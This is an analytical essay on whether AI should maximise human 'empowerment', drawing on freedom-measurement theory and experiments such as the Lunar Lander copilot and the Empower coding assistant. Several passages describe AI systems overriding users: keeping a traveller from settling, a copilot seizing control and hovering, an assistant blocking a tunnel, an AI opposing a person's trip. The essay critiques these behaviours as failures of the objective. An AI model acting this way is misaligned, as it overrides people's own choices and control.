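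Empowerment ranks every pair of options, because it assigns each one a number of bits. An empowerment maximiser will therefore prefer one of two options even when ignorance about a person's goals leaves them unranked, and it can't justify that preference by claiming that most goals agree. Cannell's argument is stronger for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, because Tarsney finds that convergence is more predictive for them. Someone who could bring about any outcome would gain nothing, by their own standards, from having fewer options.

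Another difficulty is that people can't always find the actions that would get them what they want. Cannell points out that some fairly short sequence of keystrokes would give any reader control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Measured by channel capacity, that wealth is already within reach, although nobody can work out what to type. A commenter on the essay imagines a person who has enormous influence but no way to direct it. An AI forces the person to sit at a box that encrypts their actions and uses the result to determine the fate of the universe.

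Cannell answers that the AI should count only the states a realistic agent could reach, and that any powerful AI will have to solve this problem anyway to plan for itself. But an AI that knows its own limits well might still misjudge a person's.

### A passport and an island

The limit claim does hold in some cases. Suppose a traveller lives in a village where each day is worth 1 to them. Today only, they can join a ten-day queue for a passport. The days in the queue are worth nothing, but afterwards they can live in any of eight towns, the best of which is worth 2 a day. If they don't join, they stay in the village for good. With a discount factor of γ, staying is worth 1/(1 − γ) in total and queueing is worth 2γ¹⁰/(1 − γ), so queueing is better when γ is above about 0.93. The traveller therefore stays if γ is 0.9 but queues if it is 0.99, when queueing is worth about 181 and staying is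 worth 100.

An AI that maximised the traveller's empowerment over a long enough horizon would make the same choice as a patient traveller, as Cannell predicts. It would choose the queue, because a choice of eight towns gives the traveller 3 bits of empowerment and the village gives none. It wouldn't need to know which town the traveller prefers.

Now suppose that each town is on its own island, and that anyone who settles on one has to give up their passport and can never leave. The traveller wants to live on their favourite island for good, so they queue, sail there and settle, and from then on their empowerment is zero. The empowerment maximiser's plan is the same for the first ten days, while the traveller queues, but it then keeps them in the passport office, where all eight islands are still available and every day is worth nothing to them. More patience makes the disagreement worse.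 Settling is worth 200 more than staying in the office at a discount factor of 0.99, and 2,000 more at 0.999.

Turner and colleagues describe the same behaviour in their own model, where an agent whose only reward is in one state goes there and stays. This is compatible with their theorem about dead ends, because most travellers would avoid any particular island even if each eventually settled on one.

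Readers of Cannell's essay raised a similar case from a lunar-landing game, in which an AI co-pilot that gave too much weight to the pilot's empowerment kept the craft hovering instead of landing. Cannell replies that the game is too short to test his claim. In a realistic mission, a craft that kept hovering would run out of fuel and crash, while astronauts who landed safely could go on acting for years, so an AI with a long horizon would land. This is a good answer when the final state leads to further options, but the island offers none and the traveller still wants to be there. Cannell accepts that convergence fails for some values, such as wanting to die, but it also fails for people who want to settle down.

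### Why a useful means can be a bad final goal

Turner and colleagues mention turnpike theory, a branch of economics that studies why certain paths of accumulation tend to be optimal. Drivers heading for different towns may all do best to take the same motorway for most of the journey, but each plans to leave it at some exit. Control is similarly useful because of what people later do with it. An AI whose final goal is control has no reason to stop accumulating it and pursue something else, and it may oppose anyone who wants to use their control for another purpose.

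Charlie Steiner, commenting on Cannell's essay, objects that too many different values lead to the same convergent goals, like rivers flowing into one ocean. Kind people and sadists would both end up pursuing power, and he thinks an empowering AI would prefer them to want nothing else. He also thinks Cannell repeats Schmidhuber's mistake about compression progress. In both cases, the things people admire score well on the chosen measure but not highest. Social status and intelligence are empowering, but Steiner argues that we think of them because we already want them, and then notice that they give us more control than their opposites. Searching for whatever gives people the most control might lead to something nobody wants.

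Cannell replies that nobody has to adopt empowerment as their own final goal. The AI would increase people's ability to get whatever they want, including their power over the AI itself, and they would decide how to use that ability. He thinks the AI might eventually empower people most by handing its computing resources over to them, after which it would have no reason to exist. He argues that any remaining conflict is between the short term and the long term, and that learned short-term values can deal with it.

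The handover is the strongest part of the reply, because it lets people use control as a means to other goals even though the AI treats it as an end. But the handover works only if the AI stops maximising once people have the power. Otherwise the AI still has a reason to keep the traveller in the passport office. Cannell has suggested giving the AI a date, so that it might maximise people's empowerment in 2048 without regard to how they use it in 2049. With a deadline on the tenth day, the AI would get the traveller a passport and then let them sail. Someone still has to choose the date, and a date that suits a twenty-year-old may be too late for an eighty-year-old.

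Learning people's short-term values doesn't solve the island problem either. Living on an island for good is a long-term goal, so under Cannell's division of labour the AI would judge it by empowerment and rate it poorly. To avoid this, the AI would have to learn which lasting states people want for their own sake, which is a large part of the value learning that the fourth premise was supposed to make unnecessary. Empowerment is a better guide early in a long plan, when people don't yet know where they want to end up and can keep their options open without giving up much.

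## Whether more control makes a life better

The traveller who settled on an island gave up all control to have the life they wanted. A person can also gain a great deal of control, as the formula measures it, and be no better off.

### High scores that help nobody

The channel originally ended at the agent's own sensors. Under that definition, anything that returns a person's actions to their senses raises the score. In a text-only world, a command that echoes whatever the person types does this almost perfectly. Each letter carries log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits, so a hundred letters of nonsense on a screen score 470 bits, while a free choice among a million rooms scores only about 20. A mirror does the same for gestures. Few people would want to spend their lives in front of one, although *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* remarks that people find mirrors unusually fascinating, especially in virtual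 reality.

Cannell's remedy is to end the channel at the state of the world instead. This solves the mirror case, because the person's posture is already part of the state and the reflection adds no information. The echo is harder to remove, since the text on the screen is also part of the world. If every physical difference counts, the person still gets 470 bits unless a designer excludes the screen by hand.

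The remedy doesn't solve the problem of the box that encrypts a person's actions to decide the fate of the universe. Suppose the person sets three switches, each to 0 or 1, and each of the box's eight possible outputs produces a different future. A cipher with a fixed key never turns two inputs into the same output, so the eight settings lead to eight different futures. Empowerment is therefore 3 bits, the maximum for three switches, and it would be the same if each setting had a label describing its future. But someone who doesn't know the key has only a one-in-eight chance of getting the future they want.

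The formula scores the two panels alike because it uses the best mix of actions, whether or not the person could predict the results. Modelling what the person can plan fixes this. If every possible key is equally likely, then from the person's point of view each setting is equally likely to lead to any of the eight futures. The person's uncertainty about the future is 3 bits both before and after choosing a setting, so the score is zero. This second remedy has no effect on the mirror or the echo, because the person can predict exactly what they will do, so a designer needs both remedies.

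Cannell admits a related gap. One can calculate empowerment for any output channel, even one that no agent controls, so a keyboard gets the same score whether the person in front of it is awake or asleep.

The commenter who proposed the box also thinks it would score higher than an AI that did what the person wanted. People often prefer to limit their influence. For example, they would rather not be able to destroy the sun with a typo. Heitzig and Potham (2026) object more generally, in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, that channel capacity cannot be clearly interpreted as the ability to attain goals.

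### Counting options

Even with both remedies in place, an AI would still be counting the outcomes a person can knowingly choose, and economists have long argued about whether freedom can be measured by counting. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) showed that three plausible axioms leave no other way to do it. The axioms compare menus, which are sets of options from which a person picks one:

1. Any two menus with a single option offer equal freedom, whatever the options are.
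2. A menu of two different options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
3. Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

If the ranking is also transitive, so that A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C, then one menu offers at least as much freedom as another exactly when it has at least as many options.

An example shows how the proof works. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, describes Jill, a graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. Suppose one menu offers her engineering and teaching, and another offers three jobs packing red, blue or green boxes. By the first axiom, engineering alone offers the same freedom as red boxes alone. Adding teaching to both makes {engineering, teaching} equal to {red, teaching}. Teaching alone is also equal to blue boxes alone, so adding red boxes to both makes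 {red, teaching} equal to {red, blue}. The two careers therefore offer the same freedom as two of the packing jobs. By the second axiom, {blue, green} offers more freedom than {blue}, and adding red boxes to both shows that three packing jobs offer more than two. So Jill is freer with the three packing jobs than with engineering and teaching.

Pattanaik and Xu themselves call this counting rule "naive". The economist Amartya Sen objected that a person choosing among three dreadful options is less free than one choosing among three excellent ones, so a measure of freedom has to account for what the person prefers.

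The dispute also applies to empowerment, which is measured in bits. When chance plays no role, empowerment depends only on the number of outcomes the person can choose, so it ranks menus exactly as Pattanaik and Xu do. The packing jobs score 1.58 bits, higher than the two careers, which score 1 bit.

One response is to count only options that differ enough. Ryan's (2012) survey of these rankings, *Freedom of Opportunity*, describes a later rule by Pattanaik and Xu that sorts options into as few groups of similar options as possible and counts the groups. The packing jobs then count as one option. This rule violates the third axiom, because adding the blue-box job gives Jill more choice if her other option is teaching than if it is packing red boxes. Another rule in the survey, by Klemisch-Ahlert, represents options as points in space, and a new option adds nothing if its point lies between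 existing ones. Someone has to decide how similar the options are before applying either rule, and neither rule measures how good the options are.

The opposite approach is to value a menu only by its best option. If Jill is certain to choose engineering, she loses nothing when every other option is removed. In *Freedom of Choice* (Sen, 1987), a lecture that predates the counting theorem, Sen points out that standard economics considers shoppers no worse off if every other bundle of goods disappears, as long as the one they would have bought is still available. He argues that this follows only if freedom has no value of its own.

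Options also matter when people don't yet know what they will want. Suppose Jill is equally likely to discover that she prefers engineering or teaching. Her preferred career will be worth 10 to her, the other 6, and a packing job 1 in either case.

| Menu | Options | Bits | Groups of similar options | Average value of the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Engineering and teaching | 2 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
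| Three packing jobs | 3 | 1.58 | 1 | 1 |
| All five jobs | 5 | 2.32 | 3 | 10 |

Teaching adds 2 to the average because Jill might turn out to want it, while the packing jobs add nothing. This method averages the value of the best option over the preferences a person might have, and Foster attributes it to the economist Kenneth Arrow. If every possible order of preference is equally likely, it can produce the same ranking as counting options. So counting is most defensible when one knows nothing about a person's preferences, which is the situation Cannell's argument assumes. But an AI that knew even a little about Jill could tell that the three packing jobs were worth less to her than engineering alone.

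Sen separates three easily confused questions: how much freedom a person has, how much that freedom contributes to their wellbeing, and how much weight it should have in judging what is good for society or right to do. Empowerment at best measures how much freedom a person has, so anyone proposing to maximise it also needs to answer the other two questions.

### What a person can be and do

Sen's own alternative, the capability approach, also emphasises options but is more selective about them. It starts from functionings, the things a person is or does, such as being well nourished or moving about freely. A person's capability set is all the combinations of functionings they could achieve, so it describes the lives available to them as well as the one they lead. Silva-Leander (2011) recalls Sen's contrast between a starving man and a fasting man. Both go without food, but the fasting man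 could eat, and comparing only what each achieves would miss this difference.

Empowerment also differs between the two men, since only one of them can bring about a meal. But it counts options that the capability approach leaves out. Foster reports that Sen defines capabilities as real freedoms to achieve what people "value and have reason to value", which would exclude a choice among colours of box. The capability approach also keeps nutrition, knowledge, friendship and other parts of life separate, while empowerment adds them into one total, measured in bits. Exchanging a choice between eating and not eating for a choice between two wallpapers therefore leaves the score unchanged until hunger starts to limit what the person can do.

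The capability approach requires a judgement about what people have reason to value, the sort that empowerment was supposed to avoid. Heitzig and Potham, who take inspiration from Sen, note that fundamental capabilities are difficult to list, and consider a wide range of possible goals instead.

Empowerment also ignores how a person came to lose an option. Someone may go hungry because wages are low, even though nobody stops them from working or buying food. Sen would say that they have negative freedom, the absence of interference, but lack positive freedom, which depends on what they can actually do. He thinks both matter, and that one person's deliberate violation of another's freedom may be especially bad. An AI that measured empowerment in bits would treat a road blocked by a landslide and a road blocked by a neighbour as the same loss. Foster similarly suggests that if an official had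 picked Jill's career for her, we might judge the outcome differently even if she would have picked the same one.

### Control and theories of wellbeing

Philosophers usually divide accounts of wellbeing into three kinds. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and not pain. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person living it gets what they want. Objective-list theorists hold that several things are good for people whether or not they want them, such as health, friendship, knowledge and achievement.

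Control isn't sufficient for a good life on a hedonist, desire-based or objective-list account. Suppose a woman has money, education and influence, and can travel wherever she likes. She is also in constant severe pain, which no treatment relieves but which doesn't prevent her from doing anything. Her empowerment is as high as anyone's, but a hedonist would say that her life is going badly. A desire-based account would probably agree, because she wants most of all for the pain to stop and none of her options would stop it. An objective list might include autonomy, so her control would count for something, but it would normally include health as well.

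If a treatment became available, she would take it and benefit greatly, but under the formula it would count no more than any other new option. An AI maximising her empowerment would have a reason to treat her pain only if the pain restricted what she could do. The companion in the dungeon game at first overlooked injuries in the same way.

The case for valuing control is stronger when people are contented because they have never had an alternative. Suppose Jill grew up in a village where teaching was the only job open to women, and came to enjoy it and want nothing else. Nothing is wrong with her situation according to hedonism and the simplest desire-based accounts, but it would score badly on a measure of her options. This is a reason to count control among the things that make a life good, or to use it as a check on reported happiness, but not a reason to maximise it alone.

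Cannell would reply that much of what people enjoy comes from empowerment. He explains curiosity, social status and even fun as ways of gaining control, and thinks evolution gave people a taste for them for that reason. A commenter on his essay distinguishes two versions of this claim. People might want empowerment and learn that status and fun help them get it, or they might want status and fun for their own sake, because ancestors with those desires gained more control and left more descendants. Cannell mostly accepts the second version. But then, the commenter argues, people want fun and freedom from suffering as ends in themselves, and an AI with empowerment as its goal would pursue something different for them. Even if evolution produced these desires because they led to control, satisfying them is still worthwhile when it doesn't give people more control.

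How people gain control may matter too. Another commenter, who mostly agrees with Cannell, finds power much more satisfying when it is earned, and compares being given it to using an item that makes a video-game character invincible. An objective list that includes achievement could explain this preference, but the empowerment formula can't, because it scores a person's present options regardless of how they got them.

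### Evidence from people

A well-known field experiment suggests that some control can be good for people. Langer and Rodin (1976), in *The Effects of Choice and Enhanced Personal Responsibility for the Aged*, compared two floors of a nursing home. On one floor, staff encouraged residents to make their own decisions, let them choose a night to watch a film and gave them a plant to look after. On the other, staff stressed that they would take care of the residents, and nurses watered the residents' plants. After three weeks, ratings showed overall improvement in 93 per cent of the first group, while 71 per cent of the second had declined. The study was small, and it assigned treatments to whole floors, so other differences between the floors could have contributed. It also changed residents' sense of responsibility, not just their choices. A plant and a film night add very few bits of empowerment,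 so if the benefit was real, it probably didn't come from the number of options.

Foster's case for larger menus assumes that the new options are worth having and that the burden of choosing among them doesn't outweigh their benefits. Psychologists have tested the second assumption in research on choice overload. In *When Choice Is Demotivating* (2000), Iyengar and Lepper set up a tasting table in a grocery shop with either 24 jams or 6. The larger display attracted more people, but only 3 per cent of those who stopped bought jam, compared with 30 per cent at the smaller one.

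Later work suggests that this result is not typical. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 experiments with 5,036 participants and found an average effect of almost zero, with large differences between studies. *Choice Overload* (Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman, 2015) analysed 99 observations from 7,202 participants to explain those differences, and found that overload was more likely when the options were complex, the task was difficult, people were unsure what they liked, or they wanted to decide with little effort. Extra options therefore don't generally harm people, but these results give little support to a measure that rises with every added option. Heitzig and Potham's metric accounts for human error and can favour a limited menu.

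There is better evidence that people seek something like empowerment. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) studied 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2, who made about 4.7 million attempts to combine elements. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and can create up to 720 elements by combining two at a time, for no external reward. The researchers defined an element's empowerment as the number of different elements it can lead to when combined with others. Combining life with clay creates "human", which leads to 83 elements, while combining life with space creates "alien", which leads to one.

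The researchers compared each combination a player tried with a random one the player could have tried instead. The predicted empowerment of a combination helped explain the choice, with a regression coefficient of 0.38, compared with 0.22 for a tendency to try elements the player had rarely used. Players were also more likely to continue after discovering empowering elements. Some of the effect could come from players simply choosing combinations they expected to work. In a separate check, they compared successful choices only with other successful choices, and unsuccessful ones only with other unsuccessful ones. Empowerment still had an effect, but the coefficient was only 0.08.

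They then tested whether players needed to understand their options. In Tiny Alchemy, a smaller version of the game, 97 paid participants saw ordinary names and pictures. Another 98 played Tiny Pixels, which had the same combinations but nonsense names and scrambled pictures. The Tiny Alchemy players favoured empowering combinations (coefficient 0.30) and found 89 elements on average, while the Tiny Pixels players showed no such preference and found only 28. Tiny Pixels is a mild version of the encryption box, since its players could reach the same elements but couldn't see where their choices were likely to lead. The result supports measuring what people can plan as well as what their actions could cause.

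The game records show what players sought, but not whether finding it made them happier. In *I'm the Leader and I'm Going to Save the World*, Vornhagen, Bennett and colleagues (2023) asked 250 players about times when video games had made them feel empowered or disempowered. Empowering experiences were often positive and disempowering ones often negative, but there were exceptions to both. Some players valued feeling powerless because it gave the story meaning, and others described heroic victories that came after long periods of failure. A companion that always kept as many options as possible open to them might have spoiled both kinds of experience.

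## Where empowerment and preferences come apart

People gain control partly to use it, and using it usually leaves them with less. Someone who spends their savings can no longer choose what to buy with them, and someone who accepts one job has turned down the others. An AI that maximises a person's empowerment counts these losses but ignores what the person gets in return, unless that also gives them more options. It will therefore favour saving over spending and keeping options open over committing, even when the person wants the opposite.

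### A trip that costs one bit

Suppose Ruth has £1,600, and each £100 gives her one more outcome to choose from. She has 16 possible outcomes, so her empowerment is 4 bits. She is considering a trip that costs £800, which would leave her with eight outcomes and 3 bits. To keep the sums simple, suppose she gets the money back all at once after a year. An AI that adds up her empowerment month by month, with a discount factor of γ, calculates the cost of the trip as

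1 + γ + γ² + … + γ¹¹ = (1 − γ¹²)/(1 − γ)

This comes to 7.2 bits when γ is 0.9 and 11.4 bits when it is 0.99.

Now suppose that Ruth loses 1 unit of value for each month she has less money, but that the trip is worth 20 units to her. She can never lose more than 12 units from having less money, so she should go, however patient she is. The AI advises against the trip at every discount factor because its sum leaves out the 20 units. Shortening its horizon to exclude every month after the payment would only make it indifferent, and including even one of those months produces a loss.

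The discount factor does matter when money buys short-lived options. Suppose the £800 would instead buy a rail pass that raises Ruth's empowerment to 6 bits for one month, after which she has 3 bits for the next twelve months. That is a gain of 2 bits in the first month and a loss of 1 bit in each later month. With a discount factor of 0.5, the later losses add up to about 1 bit, so the AI approves. With 0.9, they add up to about 6.5 bits, so it objects. A fixed horizon has a similar effect. The AI approves if it counts only one month after the pass expires and objects if it counts three.

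### Is spending just conversion?

In the discussion of *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell agrees that a long-term view favours saving and investing over spending. If this is a problem, he suggests matching the AI's discount factor to the person's own, so that the AI gives up some long-term options for short-term ones. He adds that doing this too much would undermine the convergence his argument relies on. The adjustment could make the AI as willing as Ruth to buy the rail pass, but it could not make the AI recommend the trip, because no discount factor gives enjoyment a positive score.

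One commenter gives the examples of tourists who board a deep-sea submarine and environmentalists who volunteer to be tied to a tree. Both groups want to commit to a decision and accept its consequences, and they give up nearly all their options for a while. Cannell replies that most spending of empowerment converts it from one kind to another. The submarine passengers exchange money for knowledge and a good story, which gives them social influence. People who spend money on an evening with friends make a similar exchange.

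Such conversions do happen, but the AI approves only if the empowerment gained makes up for the empowerment lost. Ruth's trip would do so if it gave her one extra yes-or-no choice each month, such as whether to visit a friend she had made on board. Eight outcomes times two make 16, which restores her 4 bits. If she makes no friends and tells nobody about the trip, she is one bit worse off by the AI's count, although she may have enjoyed it just as much. The AI might also send her on a different trip with more sociable passengers.

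A protester who ties themselves to a tree is harder to explain in terms of empowerment. The protest may bring influence, but it works because the protester can't easily leave. An AI that kept a knife within the protester's reach would increase their empowerment and weaken the protest. Some commitments do create options. For example, a person who can bind themselves to repay a loan can buy a house. An AI that maximised long-term empowerment would accept those commitments but resist the ones people make for other reasons, such as loyalty or love. It would resist most strongly when someone wanted to give up their power altogether.

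The commenter also doubts that designers could solve the problem by choosing a suitable cutoff. If the cutoff is too short, the AI neglects the future, and if it is too long, the AI never lets people spend their money. Any fixed number of years produces odd behaviour near the end of the period, and a cutoff that adapts to circumstances would be hard to design.

Cannell answers that death already limits how far ahead it makes sense to look. He expects an AI aligned with people to try to remove this limit by moving human minds onto computers, which would give people reason to be more patient. He also thinks the remaining conflict between pleasure and power would matter less to them, because they could have almost any pleasure for free. That might settle the dispute over Ruth's money, but even with abundance, making a commitment closes off other options. And if people remain mortal, Ruth's shorter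 future only partly resolves the dispute. The trip reduces her empowerment by fewer bits as she gets older, but the AI stops objecting completely only when she has no time left to use the money.

### The copilot that wouldn't land

Researchers had tested empowerment as a way of helping people before Cannell wrote his essay. In *AvE* ("assistance via empowerment"), Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) compared it with goal inference, in which an assistant watches what a person does, guesses their goal and helps them reach it. They illustrated the difference with a robot that operates four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but a robot that infers goals guesses wrong and opens door B. A robot that increases the person's empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves A closed because the person can't fit through it, and D closed because it leads to the same place as C.

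Their assistant learns to maximise

R_original + c × E_human

where R_original is a reward for things like avoiding collisions, E_human is an estimate of the person's empowerment, and c is the weight given to it. They tested it in a gridworld, where a simulated person tried to reach a goal but had heavy blocks in the way. The assistant could move the blocks and see the person, but it couldn't see the goal. Du and colleagues ran 100 trials with random goals for each method, and counted a trial as a failure if the person hadn't reached the goal after 1,000 steps. The table gives success rates, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets.

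| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% (4.10) | 100% (1.91) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.30) |
| Infers the goal, with every square a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Increases empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.80) |

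An assistant that inferred the person's goal was faster than one that increased the person's empowerment, and just as reliable, when it had a short, correct list of possible goals. When the list was wrong or very long, it sometimes put a block on the real goal. The person then waited next to the block, which gave the assistant no new information, so both stayed stuck. The assistant that increased empowerment didn't get stuck like this, but it took longer because it cleared space the person didn't need.

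Du and colleagues then tried the idea on people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot could replace the player's commands with its own. It earned rewards for successful landings but couldn't see where the flags were, so it had to rely on the player's last 20 commands. Calculating empowerment would have been too slow, so the researchers instead simulated ten random trajectories from each state and measured how widely the final positions varied.

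Twenty people practised for 25 rounds and then played 50 rounds with each of two copilots, one with this bonus and one without. They didn't know how the copilots differed, and the researchers varied which came first. On average, players landed successfully 33 per cent of the time with the bonus and 17 per cent without it. They also agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier, with an average rating of 6.4 out of 7 compared with 5.55 for the other.

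The evidence that players felt more in control is weaker. They rated their control at 4.7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but the difference was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of questions they asked. Players' comments suggested that the copilot stabilised the craft but reduced their control over the left and right thrusters. The copilot therefore seems to have helped most players partly by limiting their direct control.

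The results depended heavily on the weight, c. The researchers tried values from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots and got the best results at 0.001. When the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered. This is another example of the spending problem, because landing uses up the freedom to move that the copilot acts to preserve.

Cannell regards this as an ordinary tuning problem, because the copilot worked at some settings and failed at others, as machine-learning systems usually do. The commenter who described the submarine replies that the appeal of empowerment was supposed to be that an AI could safely maximise it. If giving it more weight can stop people from doing what they want, it isn't safe to maximise.

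Tuning the weight is an adequate answer if empowerment is a small bonus added to a task the designers already understand. Du and colleagues could choose a good weight because they knew players wanted to land, and judged each weight by the number of landings. But an AI with empowerment as its only goal has no separate reward for landing, which is like making the weight infinitely large. That is much closer to the copilot that hovered than to the one that helped players land. However, the experiment is only weak evidence about a better version of the goal, because it used a crude, short-sighted substitute for empowerment.

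### A patient helper with a short view

*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) describes the simulated assistant that Cannell cites as early support. The assistant was trained to keep as many states as possible within the leader's reach, but it sometimes blocked the tunnel that led to the leader's reward.

Two settings controlled how the assistant dealt with time. The look-ahead set how many steps the leader could take when the assistant counted the states the leader could reach. The discount factor set how much the assistant cared about the leader's later choices. Franzmeyer and colleagues found that the assistant blocked the tunnel when it had a short look-ahead and a high discount factor.

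A short look-ahead makes a tunnel unattractive because an agent can reach fewer squares there. In three steps, an agent can reach up to 25 squares in an open room, counting the one it starts on, but at most seven in a corridor one square wide. An assistant with a three-step look-ahead therefore treats the tunnel as a serious loss of choice, and a high discount factor probably strengthens this effect by giving more weight to all the time the leader would spend there. With a longer look-ahead, the assistant can account for the leader's ability to walk out again. Blocking the tunnel then only removes squares that the leader could have reached.

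Cannell's limit claim relies on the discount factor approaching 1. The tunnel example shows that patience isn't enough if the AI uses a short-sighted measure of power at each moment. A very patient AI could keep protecting someone from a temporary loss of options that they would gladly accept, such as three years of medical training.

The researchers also tested a game of tag in which assistants had to stop opponents from catching the leader. Assistants that increased the leader's choices did better than some trained directly for the task. Cannell suggests that they had more to learn from, presumably because a leader's choices change from moment to moment while a catch is a single event. But the leader in tag wants to stay free to move, so its goal and its empowerment hardly differ. The tunnel is a better test because the leader there has a reason to go somewhere with fewer options.

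### A coding assistant that knows when to stop

These early assistants worked in small simulated worlds. *Learning to Assist Humans Without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) made the approach easier to scale up by estimating effective empowerment with contrastive learning. Contrastive learning typically trains a neural network to tell real pairs of actions and later states from mismatched ones. If the real pairs are easy to pick out, the actions carry a lot of information about what happens later.

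*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to large language models that suggest code as a person types. These assistants often start well but go on too long, writing a large block of code based on a wrong assumption. The programmer accepts it, then spends more time fixing the mistake than the suggestion saved. The researchers wanted an assistant that would write the obvious parts and leave the important decisions to the programmer.

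The Empower method takes existing programs and cuts each one off at a random point. A language model then estimates how predictable the next part is, and the assistant learns to write the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the model gives the next four tokens (words or parts of words) probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.6. The first three have a combined probability of 0.92, but adding the fourth lowers it to 0.55, so the assistant would learn to write three tokens and stop.

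The link with empowerment comes from the formula for mutual information. What a person's next token A reveals about the future text S′ can't exceed the uncertainty about the token itself:

I(A; S′) = H(A) − H(A | S′) ≤ H(A)

When the programmer's next text is easy to predict, typing it gives them very little influence, so the assistant may as well type it for them. But text that is hard to predict isn't necessarily worth leaving to the programmer. An arbitrary variable name can be as hard to predict as the choice of an algorithm, and Empower would stop and let the programmer type either one.

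Ellis and colleagues first tested the method with a simulated programmer, played by the language model Gemma-3-27B. On 554 competitive programming problems, an assistant built on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B more than doubled the simulated programmer's success rate compared with the best alternative. The researchers also used a score that takes account of the programmer's effort. A failed program scores zero, and a correct one scores

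0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

A programmer who reads 1,000 suggested tokens and writes 200 to reach a correct solution therefore scores about 0.82. Empower also did best on this measure. An untrained assistant limited to ten tokens had nearly as many suggestions accepted in some tests but led to fewer correct programs, so Empower's benefit didn't come just from shorter suggestions.

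The user study had 18 participants. Each worked on one of two Python problems for 25 minutes without help, then spent 15 minutes with each of two assistants. Neither they nor the researchers knew which assistant came first. One assistant, the baseline, was an untrained model that could suggest up to 20 tokens at a time.

| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
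| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The difference in relevance could easily be due to chance, but the differences in overall preference, acceptance and deletions were statistically significant. People seem to have liked an assistant that interrupted them less and left more of the work to them, though they still rejected more than nine in ten of its suggestions. The untrained model made many more suggestions, so the study doesn't separate the effect of Empower's stopping rule from the effect of fewer and shorter suggestions.

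The threshold also needed tuning, because the formula alone didn't determine how much help people wanted. In the simulations, the assistant stopped once the probability of its continuation fell below about 80 per cent. For the user study, the researchers lowered the threshold to about 6 per cent because people in a pilot study tended to prefer it.

Empower avoids the spending problem because it doesn't aim to keep options open. Each line of a program rules out other programs, so an assistant that maximised the number of programs still possible might write nothing. Empower learns from existing programs, written in this case by another language model, and helps to write their predictable parts. It therefore has no incentive to stop a programmer from finishing.

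### Inferring goals instead

Goal inference deals with spending and commitment more directly. An assistant that correctly infers Ruth wants to travel will help her book the trip, and one that infers a pilot wants to land won't hover. Researchers often study this approach as an assistance game, in which a person and an AI try to maximise the same reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the AI has to infer it from the person's behaviour. Ellis and colleagues describe empowerment methods as a special case of these games, with empowerment standing in for the unknown reward.

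An assistant that infers the wrong goal may work toward something the person doesn't want, or block what they do want. An assistant that increases empowerment doesn't need to infer a goal, but it may prevent the person from settling on one. Asking people what they want would make a wrong guess less likely, although Ellis and colleagues point out that questions interrupt people and can make an assistant tiresome to use.

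Empower is a compromise between the two approaches. It predicts what the programmer is about to type, but doesn't guess what the finished program should do. Predicting the next few words is easier than predicting a person's ultimate goals, and a wrong prediction does little harm because the programmer can reject it. Mistakes are harder to correct when, for example, someone has just sold their house on an AI's advice.

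Du and colleagues suggest combining the methods, since an assistant that had blocked a goal by mistake could switch to empowerment and move the block away. The commenter on Cannell's essay considers a similar arrangement, in which the AI would keep a person's options open until it detected that they meant to commit to something, and would then help them do it. The commenter doubts that this would work. Detecting commitment is difficult because the AI has to distinguish a real commitment from a passing impulse or a mistake, which requires understanding some of the values that empowerment was meant to let it ignore.

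### What short tasks can show

The experiments show that an assistant can be useful without knowing a person's goal, at least when the person mainly needs obstacles or tedious work removed. They provide much less evidence about maximising empowerment over a lifetime. A round of Lunar Lander lasts about a minute, and players don't have to choose between saving for later and spending now. The assistants also had very limited powers. They could move blocks, fire thrusters or suggest code, but they couldn't take over the computer running the game or persuade a player to want something else.

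Cannell is right that a short game can't refute a claim about very long horizons, but for the same reason it can't confirm one. He dismisses the hovering copilot because the game was too short, yet he counts the simulated assistant that opened doors as early support and argues that experiments show goals converging on empowerment fairly quickly.

Failures in short tasks are still informative if their cause would remain in longer ones. A copilot that planned further ahead would land because of the fuel shortage Cannell imagines, so a longer horizon would fix that failure. It wouldn't remove the AI's reason for opposing Ruth's trip, because the AI's calculation leaves out the value of the trip. Greater intelligence wouldn't help either, because it would only make the AI better at finding ways to keep her at home with her savings.

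A more demanding test would let people earn and spend money over many weeks, with some purchases that led to new options and others that people simply enjoyed. The assistant would need to be able to obstruct purchases as well as help with them. Researchers could then separately increase how far ahead it plans and what it can do, and record how often people got what they had said they wanted. They would also need to track how it affects other people in the same world, because Yang and colleagues have found that an assistant can disempower a bystander while helping its user.

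## Consent, refusal and changes to the person

Ruth's trip and the pilot's landing are ordinary ways of using up control. People also turn down offers of power, ask to give up power they have, and come to want different things under someone else's influence, and in each case it matters whether they agreed.

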